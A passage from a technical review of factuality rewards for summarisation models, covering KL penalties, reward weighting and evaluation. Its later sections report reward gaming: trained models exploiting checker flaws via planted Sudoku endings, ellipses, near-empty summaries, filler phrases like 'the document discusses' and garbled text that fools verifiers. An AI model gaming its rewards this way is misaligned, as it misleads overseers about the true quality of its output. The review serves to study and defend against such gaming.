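The likelihood loss and the KL penalty both measure a distance between probability distributions, but in opposite directions. Averaged over the training data, the likelihood loss is a constant plus the first of these quantities, and the KL penalty is the second:

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)}.$$

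Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of human references, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is the earlier model. The first sum averages over what people write, so it grows without limit if the model stops writing something that people write. The second sum averages over what the model writes, so it is large when the model writes things the earlier model would almost never write.

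Suppose 60% of references add an unsupported detail and 40% don't, and the anchor model has learned these proportions exactly. It also gives gibberish a probability of one in a million. The table shows the penalty for different new models.

| New model | Likelihood anchor | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail 60% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Adds a detail 1% of the time | 2.09 | 0.86 |
| Never adds a detail | Unlimited | 0.92 |
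| Writes gibberish half the time, otherwise unchanged | 0.69 | 6.2 |

Likelihood training penalizes the change that a factuality reward is meant to produce. If the model drops unsupported details altogether, the likelihood loss becomes infinite, whereas the KL penalty is at most 0.92. The KL penalty also penalizes gibberish much more heavily than the likelihood loss does. Its weakness is that it penalizes dropping correct details as lightly as dropping false ones.

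The KL penalty still pulls the model towards unsupported facts when the anchor model was trained on flawed references, but less strongly. A developer can instead choose an anchor trained on filtered references, or on none. The penalty also needs no references during reward training, so it works on any article. In some of Scialom and colleagues' runs, half the training articles had no usable reference, and training on those articles used no likelihood term. When those articles came from CNN/Daily Mail's validation set, relevance rose from 6.21 to 6.75 and readability fell from 6.96 to 6.40. But when they came from the test set, readability was 6.89, so the missing likelihood term may not have caused the drop.

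None of the systems in the opening table was tested with both a KL penalty and a likelihood anchor on the same reward and data. The argument for a KL penalty is strong on XSum, where most references contain something unsupported. A likelihood anchor seems safer for radiology summaries, where the references mostly restate the findings and omissions are the more common error.

### Likelihood training before the reward

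The usefulness of a KL penalty depends on how good its reference model is. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) compared likelihood training, reward training and the two in sequence on seven tasks, including summarisation, translation and describing tables. It used two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). The reward runs had a KL penalty whose weight was adjusted automatically during training, and the reference model was whichever model the run started from.

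Likelihood training followed by reward training usually did best, on both the task scores and the scores meant to capture naturalness. Skipping likelihood training hurt results most on tasks that the original model could hardly do, such as ToTTo, which asks for a factually accurate sentence about highlighted cells in a table. There, the penalty for moving away from the original model pushed the new model towards nonsense, and it learned to repeat parts of its input. Penalizing distance from a likelihood-trained model instead reduced the problem. On dialogue, however, reward training alone did better, probably because likelihood training had produced a weak model.

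The film-review task gives the clearest numbers. The model continues a review, and a classifier rewards positive sentiment.

| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Likelihood | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| Likelihood, then reward with KL penalty | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| Reward without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| Reward with KL penalty, no discount | 0.651 | 41.0 |

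Without the KL penalty, the sentiment gain over the original model rose from 0.11 to 0.35, but perplexity also rose by almost 10 points. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency, but a rise that large suggests the text may have become less fluent.

The last row changes the discount factor, which is not usually called a weight. At each word, Ramamurthy and colleagues normally discount the final reward by 5% for every word still to come. In a 50-word text, the final reward counts for only $0.95^{49} \approx 0.08$ at the first word, while the KL penalty for that word applies immediately. The discount therefore strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, most of all for early words. Removing the discount raised perplexity almost as much as removing the KL penalty did, but improved sentiment far less.

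Human ratings mostly agreed with the automatic scores, but not always on whether it helped to add the standard form of reward training after likelihood training. This improved the automatic scores on all five tasks that people rated, but on two of them people preferred the model with likelihood training alone.

### What a weighted sum can reach

A model is Pareto-optimal on two scores if no other available model does better on one without doing worse on the other. Plotted on a graph, these models form a curve called the Pareto front. Trying every possible weight may not trace the whole curve.

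Suppose three models are available:

| Model | Factual consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.55 |

A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. With weight $w$ on consistency and $1-w$ on coverage, A scores $0.40 + 0.50w$, B scores $0.80 - 0.20w$ and C scores $0.55 + 0.17w$. B wins when $w$ is below 0.571 and A wins above it. C never wins because it lies below the straight line between A and B, and a weighted sum finds only points where the trade-off curve bulges outwards. A small change in weight can also change the result sharply. Moving $w$ from 0.57 to 0.58 switches the winner from B to A, which raises consistency from 0.60 to 0.90 and halves coverage.

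A rule such as "the highest coverage with consistency of at least 0.70" would choose C. The gate that Chen and colleagues use for medical answers is also more than a weighted sum, so this limit does not apply to it. Using A for 40% of articles and B for the rest would give the same average consistency as C and higher coverage, 0.64. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On*, note that a weighted sum can reach every best compromise if such mixing is possible, but that this assumption is an idealisation for a single network. Mixing would also do little for a reader who gets one of B's summaries.

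A strong KL penalty makes jumps less likely, since the best model's probabilities then change smoothly with the weights. The resulting compromises can still be very unevenly spaced. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 result that this generally happens when the weights are evenly spaced, so five runs with evenly spaced weights may give four nearly identical models and one very different one.

Varying the weights sometimes produces hardly any trade-off curve between quality and faithfulness. Lee and colleagues scored summaries of Reddit posts with one model for general quality and another for faithfulness. The two models ranked a pair of summaries the same way 43.6% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. For helpfulness and harmlessness in chatbot answers, agreement was only 26%, so improving one usually hurt the other. On the Reddit posts, many weight settings scored worse on both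 measures than some other setting. With a different quality scorer, all the settings of their system gave almost the same result.

The results also depend on how the rewards are combined, not only on their weights. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, using one faithfulness reward and two rewards for general quality. Adding the three at equal weights gave a faithfulness score of 0.653. Training a separate model for each reward and repeatedly averaging their parameters gave 0.693 and also raised both quality scores, so the weighted-sum model was not on the Pareto front. Some of the difference may come from selection, because Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of averaging weights and kept the best. The equal weights in the sum also gave faithfulness only a third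 of the total, because two of the three rewards measured quality.

### Weights chosen at run time

Mapping the curve with a separate model for each setting of the weights takes a lot of compute. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Lee and colleagues needed 102 GPU-hours to train eleven models, while a single model that accepts the weights as an input took nine GPU-hours.

Conditional Language Policy (CLP; Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) lets the user set the reward weights when asking for a summary. During training the weights vary, the model receives them along with the source, and the reward is the corresponding weighted sum. One experiment used an entailment reward and ROUGE, so the weights control how much the summary favors support from the source, as scored by a checker, over similarity to the reference. The version of CLP that makes the network's parameters depend on the reward weights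 gave better compromises than Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per reward and averages their parameters in the requested proportions.

In one of three 2026 systems that develop this approach, Lee and colleagues write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train mostly on the weights for which the model currently performs worst. On chatbot answers, this gave clearly better trade-offs between the rewards than the other methods. On summary quality and faithfulness, its lead over the next-best method was well within the variation between runs, as expected when the rewards barely conflict.

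Karouzos and Aletras train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each reward and add the adapters to a frozen model in the requested proportions. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the reward weights moved the helpfulness score over a range of 1.93, compared with 0.30 when the weights were given only in the prompt. When training varied only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights, the range shrank to less than 0.14. They didn't test a factuality reward.

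*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the weights in the prompt, and adds a penalty when the average rewards differ from the requested numbers. This suits a property like humour, which a user may want in moderation, but it suits factual consistency poorly. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a user asks for 0.3 consistency and 0.7 humour, a model with an average consistency of 0.9 is above its target, and the penalty pushes consistency down, although the other part of the loss still rewards it. Few users who care more about style want extra false statements.

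### Choosing the weights

No published ratio of reward to anchor is safe to copy, but the evidence supports a way of finding one.

1. Before training, sample several outputs per source from the starting model and score them with every reward. The typical gap between sampled and greedy scores, or the standard deviation within a group, converts printed weights into effective ones. The share of pairs that two rewards rank the same way gives an early sign of how much they conflict.

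2. Check a sample of references against their sources. If most are fully supported, a likelihood anchor is reasonable and helps to prevent omissions. If many are not, use a KL penalty, with an anchor model that can already do the task and has learned from the cleanest references available.

3. Vary the anchor's weight in multiples, for example by a factor of three each time, because its effect depends on ratios. Include a run without the factuality reward. A model with run-time weights can provide a cheap first map of the balance among several rewards. For each run, record output length, copying and the score from a checker that took no part in training, since a higher reward can come with shorter or more copied text, as in Roit and colleagues' sweep.

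4. Have people rate a few of the settings for fluency, support from the source and missing information, each as a separate question. Then set minimum standards for fluency and coverage and choose the most consistent model that meets them. Adding up the ratings would bring back the blind spot of a weighted sum.

5. Repeat the chosen setting and its nearest rival with different random seeds. Several of the differences between reward settings in this literature are small enough that a second run might reverse them.

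## How far a higher reward means fewer false statements

However well a developer sets the weights, a factuality reward can't discourage errors that the checker misses, and training can make them more common.

### What the checkers miss

Entity matching doesn't check the words between the names. Kryściński and colleagues quote a summary that begins "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods for days". In the article, Parler is the man's mother, and she faces charges over what happened to him. The name and the age both occur in the article, so the summary's source precision is perfect even though it describes the wrong person. Entity matching also misses negation, so it can't distinguish "No fracture was seen" from "A fracture was seen". Synonyms cause the opposite error. If an article mentions "Britain" and the summary mentions "the UK", a program that compares strings counts the UK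 as an invention.

Entailment models consider the words between the names, but those trained on pairs of short sentences have trouble with long premises, where a pronoun may refer to someone named a paragraph earlier. Entailment models are also weak on unfamiliar subjects. The classifier Miura and colleagues first tried on radiology reports was right only about half the time.

A third weakness is that large language models used as checkers may accept a statement because it is true, even if the source doesn't contain it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia articles, some of them rewritten to support a false claim. The model scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and in 3.1% with the rewritten ones, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world.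 That is still rare, and the rewritten sources were artificial, but news about recent events can also contradict what a model learned in training.

Checkers also respond to wording unrelated to facts. Ramprasad and Wallace found that the phrase "the document discusses" by itself scored over 0.2 higher than real summaries on four of the six checkers they tested. Appending it to a summary raised the score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors by hand. In one hand-picked example, the checker MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a claim that water has "structural memory" and 0.49 to the same claim followed by "The document discusses", while GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

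Ramprasad and Wallace didn't train a model on these scores. A KL penalty would penalize such an odd phrase, so a model might never learn to produce it. Similarly, no trained model is known to have produced the keyword strings that score well on a RadGraph reward.

### Three causes of reward gaming

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, did train models on flawed checkers. They identify three ways in which a checker learned from human labels can give high scores to bad text:

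- Some labels are wrong, and the wrong ones share a pattern.
- The labels are right, but a harmless feature happens to accompany good text in the data.
- The model writes something unlike anything in the checker's training data, so its score there is arbitrary.

Pang and colleagues studied the first cause using Sudoku, where a program can verify every output. A completed grid has 81 cells. The model received the first 36 to 80 cells, row by row, and wrote the rest. The checker was a small classifier trained on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Pang and colleagues planted 500 invalid grids among the "valid" ones, 0.05% of all the data, and made these the only grids ending in 7.

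The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, but it accepted all of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. When a generator was trained on the classifier's reward, its average reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained with the likelihood loss on the same grids labeled valid, including those with planted errors, produced 74.7% valid grids.

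The second cause appeared in machine translation. Experts had marked errors in a set of translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") fell outside the marked errors. A checker trained on these labels gave ellipses a reward close to the maximum, and by the end of training more than three-quarters of the sampled translations contained one. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 after likelihood training.

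As an example of the third cause, Pang and colleagues trained a summariser using a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy as the reward. More than 90% of the trained model's summaries had two tokens or fewer, while the shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven. An almost empty summary is arguably faithful, so the classifier may not have been wrong. Roit and colleagues also observed omissions, but less extreme ones.

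These experiments show that gaming can happen with a very accurate checker, but not how often it happens. Pang and colleagues used small models, and in the Sudoku runs they chose the KL weight that gave the highest reward, the setting most likely to expose gaming.

### Do gains carry over to other checkers?

If a reward removes false statements, checkers not used in training should also give higher scores. *X-FACTOR* (Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with seven checkers, though without reinforcement learning. One experiment generated several summaries of each article with the summariser PEGASUS, selected the one that scored highest on one checker, and scored it with the other checkers. The table gives the CNN/Daily Mail results for four checkers. SummaC applies an entailment model to pairs of sentences, CTC measures how well the words align with the article, FactCC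 is Kryściński and colleagues' classifier, and FactGraph is a classifier that also uses graphs of each text's meaning.

| Summary chosen by | SummaC | CTC | FactCC | FactGraph | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 38.2 | 87.0 | 42.5 | 78.0 | 38.8 |
| SummaC | 52.5 | 89.1 | 50.9 | 79.5 | 35.9 |
| CTC | 44.7 | 91.5 | 50.6 | 82.3 | 36.0 |
| FactCC | 42.4 | 88.1 | 65.1 | 80.5 | 36.6 |
| FactGraph | 44.0 | 88.5 | 49.1 | 88.6 | 35.7 |

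Selecting outputs with one checker also raised their scores on the other checkers, but by less. FactCC's score rose by 22.6 points when FactCC selected the outputs and by 6.6 to 8.4 points when another checker did. On average, across all twelve pairings of one checker for selection and a different one for scoring, about a third of the gain carried over. The rest presumably reflects quirks of the selecting checker, so a gain measured only with the checker used in training is a poor guide to how many errors have disappeared.

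On XSum, improvements in the reward carried over less to other factuality scores. Choosing among PEGASUS's candidate summaries by FactCC raised the FactCC score from 32.6 to 45.1, but raised no other factuality score by more than 0.7 points. PEGASUS had been trained on XSum's flawed reference summaries, so perhaps few of its candidates were free of errors.

Chaudhury and colleagues also used three of the checkers to filter XSum's training data, then fine-tuned a new summariser on what was left. Filtering with SummaC raised the scores from FactGraph (19.3 to 30.6), FactCC (32.6 to 38.8) and CTC (78.6 to 81.6), but lowered the score from an entailment model trained on ANLI (75.9 to 69.7) and ROUGE-1 (44.1 to 38.1). Filtering with the ANLI model itself also lowered the ANLI score, to 69.3. That filter kept only about 6,500 of more than 200,000 examples, so the lack of data may have outweighed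 the benefit of cleaner references.

Agreement between checkers doesn't prove that the summaries are better either, because they may all give vague text higher scores. For an article on violence in South Sudan, the model trained on ANLI-filtered data produced only "South Sudan's civil war is spiralling out of control." Chaudhury and colleagues judged this factual but lacking in detail.

### How accurate current detectors are

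Checkers have improved a lot since then. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter detector that gives a verdict and an explanation for each claim. They compared it with other detectors on 12 datasets covering summaries, retrieved documents, dialogue and other tasks. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Detector | Average | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
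|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 62.3 | 86.9 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 72.7 | 93.5 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 79.0 | 92.4 |

Checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, a difference that matters when a reward has to score millions of outputs. All five detectors scored lowest on news summaries, from either CNN/Daily Mail or XSum. Researchers developed most of the early factuality rewards on these two datasets.

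Unreliable labels limit how high a benchmark score can go and still be meaningful. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmarks because an earlier audit had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

Detectors score lower on harder tests. For *FaithBench*, annotators labelled summaries of 75 articles on which detectors had often disagreed. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, language models used as judges reached a balanced accuracy of 60.8% to 84.0% on FaithBench. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the best detector had an average F1 of 80.5 on RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled responses, but 72.5 on its summaries.

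Suppose a detector correctly classifies 86% of supported claims and 86% of unsupported ones, and that 10 claims in 100 are unsupported. It then flags 8.6 of the unsupported claims and 12.6 of the 90 supported ones, so most of the claims it flags are supported. Training on its verdicts would still favour supported claims on average, but it would also often penalise the model for a true statement, which creates another incentive to say less.

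Si and colleagues didn't test FaithLens as a reward. Yang and colleagues did use a detector as a reward, but they trained the generator to write unsupported answers that the detector would miss, so that they could train a better detector on them. Without further checks, the generator's average reward reached 1.0, yet none of ten inspected answers contained an unsupported statement. The generator had learned to write faithful answers, which the detector correctly passed but the reward counted as missed errors.

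The reward failed even though the detector was right, because the formula relied on the assumption that every answer contained an error. Yang and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only answers that lacked the known correct answer or named something found in neither the source nor the question, and by penalising empty replies and refusals. After this change, nine of the ten answers in a second sample were unsupported, as intended.

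### Would better checkers solve the problem?

There is good evidence that factuality rewards help. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, human ratings of support rose almost as much as the classifier's own scores, although the classifier's scores remained far too high. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) varied the checker. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, each with a checklist of criteria for a good answer. A language model marked which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong checker, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

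At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met and calculated what percentage the whole panel rejected. With the weak checker, this rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong checker kept improving until the end of training.

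However accurate the reward, optimisation tends to exploit its remaining errors. Pang and colleagues cite a theoretical result from 2022 that, for any useful substitute for the true reward, some change to the model will raise the substitute while lowering the true reward. This doesn't establish that training will find such a change, but training did find one for the Sudoku generator, whose checker was 99.3% accurate.

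A checker that is more accurate on a fixed test set can be a worse reward for training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used small language models to check answers to maths problems. Fine-tuning one of them on checking raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on the hard cases. But the model trained with the fine-tuned checker learned to fool it, and its best average score on maths tests was 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the model trained with the original checker. Checkers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool with garbled text or empty characters. Those that gave only a verdict were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no gaming.

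Other studies have found that training works almost as well with a checker that errs at random 20% of the time as with a perfect one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that these results conflict because the outcome depends on whether the checker accepts the same mistake on many inputs. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They kept the checker's error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

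Before reward training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut this to 2.5%, because the model lost reward for giving that answer on the other 63 problems. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the average rose to 16%, though one of the ten runs accounted for most of the increase. At a higher learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points. In another test, two repairs removed the same number of checker errors, but the resulting true accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

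The Sudoku result fits this explanation. In the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the anchor model. An anchor model trained on those grids should have produced a final 7 about 0.1% of the time, so grids ending in 7 should have stayed rare. But a final 7 earned the reward on every puzzle, while the correct completion changes from puzzle to puzzle. Slightly higher scores for the 7s, combined with a weak KL penalty, could also explain the result.

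For a factuality reward, this suggests that the checker's most dangerous errors are those a model can exploit for any source, such as accepting an unsupported job title because it sounds plausible. Misreading one unusual sentence probably does little harm. The suggestion is untested on summaries, and the multiplication model is far smaller than any text generator in use. Leniency seems to be the worse kind of bias, though. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a program could compute the true reward exactly, and training on an over-lenient checker lowered that reward in every run.

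Even a perfect checker measures only the criteria its designers thought to include. With the strong checker, judges who used Mahmoud and colleagues' checklists preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without the checklists preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant, because most criteria rewarded including something and few penalised errors.

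### What a sound evaluation needs

An evaluation needs at least a checker that played no part in training, preferably one from another model family. Jeong and colleagues first measured support with GPT-4.1, then repeated the test on research papers with Gemini 3.0 Flash and found the same pattern. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* offers weaker evidence because it trained on a faster version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original. Both versions check claims the same way, so they are likely to share many errors. Unrelated checkers can share errors too. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak checker made about seven times as many mistakes as their strong one, but both made nearly the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

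Human ratings are therefore still necessary, from people who can see the source and don't know which system wrote each text. Reliable ratings take many people. Kryściński and colleagues cite a study in which agreement between raters became good only with 12 ratings per item. Evaluations also need enough texts to detect an improvement. If training cuts the share of faulty summaries from 10% to 5%, a test needs about 430 summaries from each system for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the human evaluations of factuality rewards used 100 or fewer.

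Support from the source needs a separate assessment. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct medical answers, a composite quality score rose from 3.42 to 3.65. Factual support, one of the score's five parts, fell from 3.25 to 2.82, but gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the loss.

Length and coverage belong next to the error rate, as this made-up example illustrates.

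| Model | Claims per summary | Unsupported claims | Share unsupported | Key facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6 of 8 |
| Reward A | 10 | 1 | 10% | 6 of 8 |
| Reward B | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 3 of 8 |

Both rewards halve the error rate. B also leaves the fewest false statements per summary, but its summaries omit half the key facts. A useful control is to ask the untrained model for summaries of five claims. If its error rate also drops to 10%, reward B has only taught the trained model to be brief. Copying needs a similar control, like the one Ladhak and colleagues built from models that copied to different degrees. It helps to report both the length of copied passages and the share of copied words, as Roit and colleagues did.

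A developer can easily detect some ways to game the reward before training starts by editing a few hundred outputs and rerunning the checker. The edits can be adding a filler phrase, appending an irrelevant sentence from the source, cutting each output to two words, or reversing a negation. If any of the first three edits raises the score, or reversing a negation doesn't lower it, the reward needs repair or an additional term.
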